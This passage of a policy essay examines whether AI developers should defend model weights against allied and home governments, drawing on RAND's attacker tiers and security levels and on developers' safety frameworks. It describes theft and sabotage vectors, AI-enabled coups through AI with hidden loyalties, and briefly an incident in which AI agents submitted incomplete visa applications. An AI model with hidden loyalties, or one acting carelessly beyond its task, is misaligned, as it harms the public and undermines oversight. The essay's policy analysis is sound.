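| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

OC3 insiders have far less money and expertise than the criminal groups, but they already have access. The tiers describe operations rather than countries, so one intelligence service can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few they consider most important.

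OC4 and OC5 attackers can also draw on state resources, which RAND says include legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. RAND does not define legal cover, but the term presumably means that domestic law protects the attackers and requires others to help them. GCHQ had both advantages when it ran the MUSCULAR tap in Britain.

The budgets can overstate the cost of a state operation. A service that has already built its tools can reuse them, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

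### How the feasibility scores work

RAND asked its experts how likely each tier was to succeed with each vector, and turned their answers into rough average scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for five of the vectors:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
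| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In candidate placement, the attacker trains someone to be a strong applicant for a sensitive job and waits for the company to hire them. Criminal groups have at most a 20% chance of succeeding, though they are good at bribing existing employees. A standard state operation has a 40 to 60% chance, and a top-priority one has more than an 80% chance. States have an advantage because companies look for similar qualities in applicants, so an intelligence service that regularly places agents can use people it trained before it chose the target.

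The scores assume an average technology company with only basic protection, so a 5 does not mean that a top service would succeed four times out of five against a developer with good vetting. Success also means only a useful step towards the weights, and the attacker may need several more. On the other hand, each score covers a single attempt. If two independent attempts each have a 50% chance, there is a 75% chance that at least one will succeed.

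The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins but disagreed widely about human intelligence, physical access and supply chains. States have the greatest advantage over criminals in the last three, so the estimates are least reliable where a developer worried about states most needs them.

In RAND's table, nine attack vectors, including candidate placement, score 1 for the three lower attacker tiers and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A developer that plans only for criminals could therefore ignore them. RAND's text gives the number as eight.

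### Five security levels

Each security level should stop the attacker tier with the same number, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

- SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and modern commercial security products.
- SL2 applies the industry's best practice throughout the company and keeps the weights only on monitored servers. RAND notes that it does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at this level.
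- SL3 is the first level to address insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person has to approve sensitive actions. It requires two independent layers of security.
- SL4 relies on hardware instead of trusting software. It limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, keeps the weights encrypted while the chips use them, and requires the company to vet investors. It has four independent layers.
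- SL5 stores weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers, and allows nobody in unsupervised. It has eight independent layers.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte file. Some of RAND's experts considered the limit extremely useful, while others thought it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

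They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concludes that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

### Which states RAND means

RAND does not define any tier by country. It says most of its analysis of states assumes "an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights". For a developer in San Francisco, France and Israel are foreign nations just as China is, so the wording covers friendly states without mentioning them.

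RAND often uses the United States as an example of what a capable state can do. To show the scale of state operations, it cites 231 American cyber operations in 2011 and an American military cyber budget of at least $3.7 billion in 2020, alongside estimates for China and North Korea. Its list of real attacks includes the ownership of Crypto AG by the CIA and German intelligence, the NSA's alleged back door in Dual EC, and the CIA's tools for hacking phones and computers, which leaked in 2017. The list also includes attacks by China, Russia and the Soviet Union.

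RAND uses these examples to show that a method works, not to suggest that America or its allies might steal a developer's weights. But these well-documented cases also show that friendly services have the necessary skills.

RAND also explains why a developer may not learn which country is behind an approach to its staff. A recruiter can hide who they work for and invent an employer and a cause to suit the employee's beliefs. Either a friendly or a hostile intelligence service could pose as a consultancy or a campaign group.

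RAND gives one explicit warning about developers' own governments. It writes that developers will have a significantly harder time protecting their weights than its analysis implies if their country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations "on their own soil". It does not name any such countries. The warning most obviously fits authoritarian governments, but it could apply in part to the United States, where Section 702 compels companies to cooperate on American soil.

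### Legal orders and seizure by force

RAND does not list legal compulsion as a separate attack vector, but covers parts of it under several others. The closest is organisationally approved access, in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly let the attacker in, perhaps for payment. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation around 2000. RAND also notes that governments may legally require suppliers to weaken their products, and that a state can extort cooperation by threatening people with prison.

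RAND's tiers are a poor measure of organisationally approved access. RAND scores this access 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, as if success depended mainly on money and staff. A foreign service might need both to win over a company's leaders, but a home state with a valid order needs little of either.

None of the measures in RAND's summaries of the five security levels deals with a court order. The SL5 rule against spare keys and other systems for recovering access would help a little, because a government would have no spare key to demand. But the government could still order an employee with ordinary access to use that access.

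RAND treats force similarly. An armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, but a military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, presumably because of the enormous cost and likely retaliation that RAND describes. Both apply to a foreign invader, but RAND's main example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers into data centres across its own country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A government that seized a data centre at home might face lawsuits or protests, but not a foreign army, so we can infer little about the home state from the score.

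### RAND's later reports

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five tiers to algorithmic secrets. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines a parallel set of five insight security levels. The 20 experts consulted for the paper thought that leaks through people and careless processes were highly feasible for every tier, including amateurs. A friendly intelligence service would therefore not need an OC5 operation to learn a training method.

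The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the top two levels, this means shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications, some of which may require government support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not define attackers by country either. Their main example of why algorithms matter between great powers is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that competed with American models despite using much less computing power. They cite it as an example of efficient methods, not theft.

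*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to make developers improve their security. In the strictest, Congress would require standards designed to withstand "nation-state threats", and government inspectors would check compliance. In the loosest, companies would regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence, tested their defences and helped with vetting. The home state has a leading role in every approach except one, in which an industry body certifies companies. In principle, "nation-state threats" includes threats from friendly states.

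RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also describes an SL5 design for data centres that run finished models, which should withstand "the most-advanced nation-state adversaries". Special devices let data through in only one direction, and the designers use mathematical proofs to check that critical parts work as intended. The design limits connectivity and uses software that operators cannot easily change. Researchers who train and modify new models would find those limits much harder to accept, so the design solves only part of the problem.

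### What the developers have promised

Anthropic states most clearly which attackers its promises leave out. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, in steps called AI Safety Levels. The security standard for the third step, ASL-3, covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider.

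According to Anthropic's summary of the change, version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion of insiders from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Later that month, the company released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under the AI Safety Level 3 standard, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

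These exclusions apply whatever the attacker's nationality. An employee recruited by Saudi officials, as happened at Twitter, would be a state-compromised insider just as a Chinese agent would. An operation like GCHQ's against Belgacom's engineers would count as a state programme aimed at a particular company. The policy left out state programmes on the ground that the model would not add much to what such attackers could already do. That reasoning addresses the risk that they would misuse the model to cause harm, but not the risk that a government would take the weights to help its own AI industry.

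Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP on 24 February 2026, so these clauses show what it promised when ASL-3 began and may not match its current commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Anthropic also said in its announcement that some safeguards were "difficult for one company to achieve alone", citing RAND's judgment about SL5.

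In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI promises security good enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". This standard does not cover theft by any government.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Only the SL4 recommendation aims to stop ordinary state operations, and by RAND's account SL2 does not cover insiders either.

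The other two documents are less specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists the controls that a dangerous model needs, such as layered defences and restricted access, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promises to prevent hacking and theft of its most dangerous models as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Neither document excludes states, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the companies have prepared for state attackers.

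A company may also do more than it promises. Anthropic has hired dozens of people for counter-intelligence work, which suggests that it takes state recruitment seriously even though its 2025 policy excluded that threat.

### Whether the documents leave friendly states out

| Document | Date | Highest attacker covered | Friendly states | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, on model weights | 2024 | OC5, though SL5 is not yet achievable | Covered by the tiers; some appear as examples | One warning, but otherwise outside the analysis |
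| Mitch and colleagues, on compliance | 2025 | "Nation-state threats" | Covered by the general phrase | Regulator, tester and source of intelligence |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, on algorithmic secrets | 2026 | OC5 | Covered by the tiers | Possible helper at the top levels |
| Meta's framework | February 2025 | None specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's framework | April 2025 | None specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
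| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 | Criminal groups and untargeted state programmes | Targeted operations excluded, as for all states | Not mentioned separately |
| xAI's framework | August 2025 | Non-state actors | Excluded, as are all states | Excluded, as are all states |
| Google DeepMind's framework | September 2025 | OC4, for models that automate AI research | Covered by RAND's levels | Not mentioned |

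RAND defines attacker tiers by people, time and money, so a tier includes any intelligence service that has them, friendly or hostile. The exclusions in Anthropic's and xAI's plans apply to hostile governments as well as friendly ones. The claim that security plans leave out friendly states is therefore wrong about RAND's definitions and misleading about Anthropic and xAI.

RAND leaves each company to decide which countries belong in the upper tiers, and friendly states are more likely to be left out at that step. An obvious public source for an American developer is the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which RAND cites and which concentrates on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ro Khanna's request to developers similarly covered only hostile actors.

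Many defences work equally well whichever countries a developer considers potential attackers. A limit on outgoing data slows a British intruder as much as a Chinese one, and two-person approval works against any single recruit. The choice matters for defences that depend on knowing who the attacker might be, such as SL4's vetting of investors, background checks that look for ties to particular countries, and decisions about where to build new data centres. A company that worries only about hostile states might approve an investment from a Gulf sovereign fund without much scrutiny.

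RAND's tiers fit a friendly foreign intelligence service but not the developer's home government, which can compel access. The measures RAND recommends against the strongest attackers would probably require that government's help.

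## Arguments for and against defending against friendly governments

Officials' public warnings about espionage, which a developer might use to decide which countries to defend against, seldom mention a friendly government.

### Whom officials and journalists name

On 16 October 2026, three days after the Justice Department announced Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, discussed AI and espionage on CNBC. According to Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times, he said the OpenAI case showed how far people would go to overtake American leadership in AI or stay close to it. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals with "significant technical capability", which does not amount to accusing them of spying on AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that he did not call the OpenAI case state-sponsored.

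Other officials have described the threat in terms that could include friendly states. In 2024 Mike Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told NPR that the same four countries were the most active but that others were also trying to steal intellectual property (Ivashkiv, 2024, *US complains of extensive scale of spies and cyberattacks*). He did not name the other countries in the published account.

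The New York Times named some friendly governments in its investigation of 2 December 2026. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) quotes the newspaper's phrase "Persian Gulf states" and reports that the investigation relied on court records and more than 20 interviews. Iran also borders the Gulf, but Americans normally use the phrase for the Arab monarchies, which are US security partners. The only Gulf case in Prokerala's account is Alfozan's, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a government. The people the newspaper interviewed may know of other Gulf cases.

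Writers on AI security also tend to focus on hostile states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote mostly about China in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, but also mentioned Russia, Iran and North Korea. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to stop "the world's most cyber-capable institutions", a description that fits the NSA at least as well as any Chinese agency.

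### The home state's powers and its help

A developer might choose not to defend against its own government because the government can already get what it wants without an attack. For example, the US government's reviews of models' hacking abilities are voluntary, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government has leverage through contracts, research funding and export controls.

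The argument that friendly governments can use legal powers instead of covert access is convincing for chat logs, which a warrant or directive can reach. It is weaker for model weights, which surveillance laws were not designed to cover. It is also weaker for contract terms, since Anthropic refused the terms the Pentagon wanted and went to court. An official who expects a refusal or a lawsuit has a reason to prefer covert access. Defences against covert copying do not obstruct a lawful order, but they force the government to use one, which gives the company's lawyers a chance to object. The argument is also weak for friendly foreign governments, most of which have few legal powers over an American developer.

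Another argument against defending against the home state is that developers need its help. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that did not. Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, also argued that only a government can test such defences properly, because private testers cannot place spies in a company or threaten its suppliers' staff. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed expert who thought China could probably steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them were its first priority. Through the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, led by the White House with the NSA taking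 part.

Developers depend on governments for help with security, but those governments can still harm them. A developer can accept a list of suspicious internet addresses without giving the NSA a map of its network, though it will find it harder to limit what it reports after a break-in. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says the White House has asked Emil Michael to develop ways for developers to notify the government of breaches and hacks. Michael signed the memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company might have to tell a legal opponent where its defences had failed.

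Government help can also shrink. According to Prokerala, the Trump administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought 25 criminal cases over technology theft and related offences by the end of 2024. The White House denies neglecting the problem and, according to Key4biz, says counter-intelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025.

### Whether theft by an ally does less harm

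Theft by an ally probably does less harm to the developer's country than theft by an adversary. France is much less likely than Russia to use a stolen American model against American hospitals or power stations. Ladish argues that a government willing to steal a model would probably also be careless in using it, because it would be under pressure to catch up. The argument also applies to allies, but an ally is under less pressure if it expects its partner to share some of the benefits.

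The thief's nationality matters less to the company and its users than to the government. Corning's fibre secrets were worth as much to a French competitor as to a Soviet one, and Saudi critics on Twitter had more to fear from Saudi Arabia than from China. A government planning for national security can therefore reasonably rank friendly states lower as threats than a company protecting its own secrets and its customers' safety would.

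### Whether defence is hopeless

Some people doubt that any company can keep out an agency such as the NSA. Ladish agrees that the most advanced states can get into almost any target, but he stresses that doing so is expensive. An attack that uses a secret software flaw can cost millions of dollars to develop, and each use risks losing it, because the victim may notice and the manufacturer may fix the flaw. States therefore have to choose their targets, and a better defence can persuade them to choose another target or method. Google's encryption had this effect on the tapping of traffic between its data centres.

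AI developers are far from secure enough that only the NSA could get in. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3, and Thiergart gave a similar estimate in a 2025 talk, *Security*. Small groups have since broken in within days or hours. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox article, reports that security testers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours and that a start-up founded by former government employees reached Anthropic's internal messages in under 12. Even if developers can't stop the NSA, most friendly services are weaker, and ordinary security improvements would make their work harder.

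### Contracts, suspicion and missing evidence

A developer that publicly names an ally as a potential attacker could lose contracts, investment and permission to build. This is a plausible reason not to name allies in public, though no developer appears to have given it, and it does not justify leaving them out of private plans. According to Mint, OpenAI's training warns employees about "state-sponsored actors", a phrase that covers friendly states without offending any of them.

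Even a private list could do harm, because managers might start to distrust employees from the countries on it. Officials have already described AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness, and a longer list could extend the same suspicion to Saudi, Israeli or French engineers. The Pentagon's treatment of David Tenenbaum shows how such suspicion can damage an innocent person's career. Developers can avoid much of this harm by planning around methods, such as unexplained payments or searches unrelated to an employee's job, instead of countries.

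Public lists may also undercount operations by friendly governments. Ladish says most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of hacking, and Western security firms may publish less about their own side. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that friendly states leave AI developers alone, but it does not show that these states are attacking them. China still accounts for most known cases, so a developer with a limited budget has good reason to spend more on defending against China.

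### Shifting alliances and second copies

One argument for defending against allies is that an ally may turn hostile and keep what it took. This argument is weaker for model weights than for other secrets, because alliances rarely collapse before a model becomes obsolete. It is stronger for private conversations, which can embarrass or endanger people for decades, and for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which remains dangerous after newer models replace it.

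An ally's copy is also one more place an enemy can steal from. The Shadow Brokers' leak of the NSA's Windows hacking tool shows how much damage a stolen tool can do. The group first appeared in August 2016, offering to auction tools taken from the agency. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the tools. The American and British governments later blamed two of the states on Clayton's list for attacks that used the leaked tool: North Korea for WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia for NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017.

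A spy agency guards its most secret files better than most companies do, but a second copy of the weights adds to the total risk however well the agency protects it. For example, if the developer and the agency each had a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be almost 10%. The agency could also make further copies without the developer's knowledge by using the weights on more machines or sharing them with partners.

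### Courts, legislatures and sole access

Covert access also avoids oversight. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because Hegseth announced his measures, and members of Congress could argue over renewing Section 702 because they knew roughly what it did. Neither would be possible if an agency secretly copied a model. The agency's lawyers and a few legislators might know, but the company could not tell them what the copy could do or where it was unreliable.

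Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a greater danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have normally needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group that has sole access to the most capable systems. A home government that had secretly copied the weights could remove the developer's restrictions and run the model without anyone outside its own circle seeing the results.

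This argument applies mainly to the home state. If a foreign ally had its own copy, access would be less exclusive, which might make a seizure of power harder but would increase the other risks of theft. Keeping the government out does not solve the problem, because a company's executives could also abuse sole access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems, with rules on their use. Their argument depends on AI becoming able to replace soldiers and officials on a large scale.

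### Sabotage by an ally

An ally that fears another country's lead in AI might try to slow that country down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage AI projects they find threatening, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as attacks on data centres. They were mainly thinking of the United States, China and Russia. *Threat Model*, a chapter of the SL5 standard, also notes that hostile states want to acquire AI capabilities or to "prevent rivals from doing so".

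The reasoning could also apply to a middle power, a country with a capable intelligence service but no leading AI developer. Such a country might lack the computers to make much use of stolen weights, but it would need only access to sabotage a training run. It might also fear that a partner with far more powerful AI would stop treating it as an equal, or would cause an accident that harmed other countries.

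Friendly states have occasionally used sabotage. In July 1985 agents of France's DGSE sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland, New Zealand, to stop it from protesting French nuclear tests, killing a photographer on board. France denied responsibility for weeks before admitting it, and its relations with New Zealand suffered for years. The case shows that a government will sometimes accept such consequences when it considers a private organisation's work a threat to its own security. There is no public evidence that an ally has sabotaged an AI developer, and spying remains much more likely.

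A developer that wants to prevent sabotage needs defences beyond those against theft. A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from corrupting the training data. The developer would have to check that nobody had altered its data, code or weights, and keep clean copies so it could start again.

### An elected government's claim

Some argue that an elected government is entitled to see and control frontier AI systems, and that treating it as an attacker is a mistake. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold calls for the most dangerous models to be subject to government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and rules that treat the models and training methods as state secrets. Arnold has written books on excessive government secrecy, so his proposal does not come from habitual trust in officials.

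Clayton similarly wants the government to be informed at each step without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk. He cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. Outsiders can reasonably want a public authority to know about such failures, since nobody elected the companies' executives. Officials may also have good reasons for secrecy, since warning a developer they suspect of hiding a dangerous model could allow it to destroy the evidence.

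The claim is strongest for access that a law authorises and a judge or legislature can examine, including access under a secret warrant. It does not support copying a model without such authority, because the voters' representatives have not approved it. It also gives foreign governments no right to the model, although its misuse may harm their citizens. Those governments can ask for access to test it, as Britain did with Anthropic's Mythos.

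People who accept all this may still disagree about whether existing supervision is good enough. Those who trust the secret surveillance court and the congressional committees will see little need to defend against the NSA, while those who think MUSCULAR showed the limits of that supervision will want the developer's own security as a further check. Ladish takes a middle position. He fears a government monopoly over the technology but sees no way to reach SL5 without government help, so he wants a partnership with strong controls on the government.

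### A worked example of SL4 and SL5 measures

Suppose an American developer is strengthening its security from SL4 towards SL5. It also plans a data centre in a Gulf partner state and is negotiating an investment from that state's sovereign fund, much as xAI has worked with Humain. Its security measures come from RAND's levels, Aschenbrenner's list and the SL5 standard, except for the choice of sites, which any developer has to make.

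| Measure | If the attacker is a friendly foreign state | If the attacker is the home state |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on data leaving the machines that hold the weights | No change | No change |
| Two people to approve sensitive actions | No change | No change |
| Isolated network for the weights | No change | No change |
| Weights encrypted while chips use them | Little change | The chip maker may also face American orders |
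| Government vetting of staff | Add questions about partner states | The vetting agency learns whom it could pressure |
| Encryption devices approved by the NSA | Little change | Add a device that the NSA did not design or approve |
| Break-in tests by the NSA | Ask whether partner services will see the results | Use private testers as well, and limit what the NSA keeps |
| Choice of data centre sites | Keep the best weights out of the partner state | Little change |
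| Vetting of investors | Include partner states' funds | Little change |

"No change" means the measure works equally well against covert copying by a friendly or a hostile government. None of these measures would stop a lawful order to the company.

Defending against friendly governments changes vetting, because a government check focuses on the countries the government worries about. The developer could also ask applicants for sensitive jobs about obligations to any foreign official, whatever the country. The SL5 standard divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter checks at each level. *Open Questions* leaves undecided whether private vetting is enough or the government has to take part. If the government does take part, the developer should consider what happens to the files. Applicants for American security clearances disclose their debts, past relationships and foreign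 contacts, and Ladish notes that Chinese hackers stole 22 million such records.

Following an NSA rule, the SL5 standard also calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. This protects against a friendly government only if that government cannot influence both suppliers. Switzerland had two domestic suppliers, Crypto AG and Omnisec, and both sold machines with weak encryption.

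Defending against friendly governments would most affect decisions about data centres. A developer would not build one in a hostile country, but it may place model weights in a friendly one, where courts can order access, police can enter, and the authorities can pressure local employees' families. Encryption helps, but the people who control the building have years to look for a way around it. The developer could run older or smaller models there and keep its best ones at home, but this would mean slower service or fewer sales.

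The developer should first check what information the investment contract entitles the fund to receive. A shareholder with a board seat and early access to research results could obtain secrets without spying. A passive stake carries less risk, though the fund may later use its money as leverage.

### Mistral and Cohere

For developers outside the United States, the ally with the greatest reach is usually the United States. Mistral is French and relies on Nvidia's chips. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, has used an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Clayton assured senators, in written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), that Section 702 authorises collection only on foreigners outside the United States, a group that includes most of the two companies' employees.

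The Five Eyes custom against spying on one another's communications covers Canada but not France, so Cohere has some informal protection that Mistral lacks. But Canada's cyber defence agency is part of its signals intelligence agency, a close partner of the NSA, while France's agency, ANSSI, is separate from its intelligence services. Cohere would therefore be asking for help from an agency with more reason than ANSSI to keep American secrets.

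The American rule against collecting trade secrets to help American companies protects both developers, but it may not last. Newsbeast's *Το Πεντάγωνο σχεδιάζει να φτιάξει το δικό του μυστικό δίκτυο κατασκόπων* (2026) reports that David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director who advises Anthropic, recently argued that intelligence agencies should share economic secrets with American technology firms without worrying too much about giving them a commercial advantage. The article also summarises a Washington Post report that the Pentagon plans a deep-cover spying programme for economic warfare against China and other American competitors. The Pentagon denied the report, and the article does not say whether allied companies would count as competitors.

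There is no public evidence of an American operation against Mistral or Cohere. Such an operation would probably target their customers' data rather than their weights, since American developers have more capable models and Mistral already publishes many of its weights. Governments and armies that do not want to depend on American companies have reason to choose Mistral or Cohere, so the two may hold documents and conversations that an American agency could not get from an American developer.

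Both can take most of the measures in the table unchanged, but should be more careful about those that depend on American agencies. The SL5 standard builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, which once published Dual EC, and MATS, an AI safety research programme, says that specialists from the American intelligence community took part in the SL5 work. Nobody has shown that they weakened it, and a published list of controls is easier to check than a secretly generated number like the one in Dual EC. A French developer could adopt the list and still choose its own encryption, testers and vetting service. If Mistral vetted its investors, it would also have to look at the American venture capital firms that funded its early growth.
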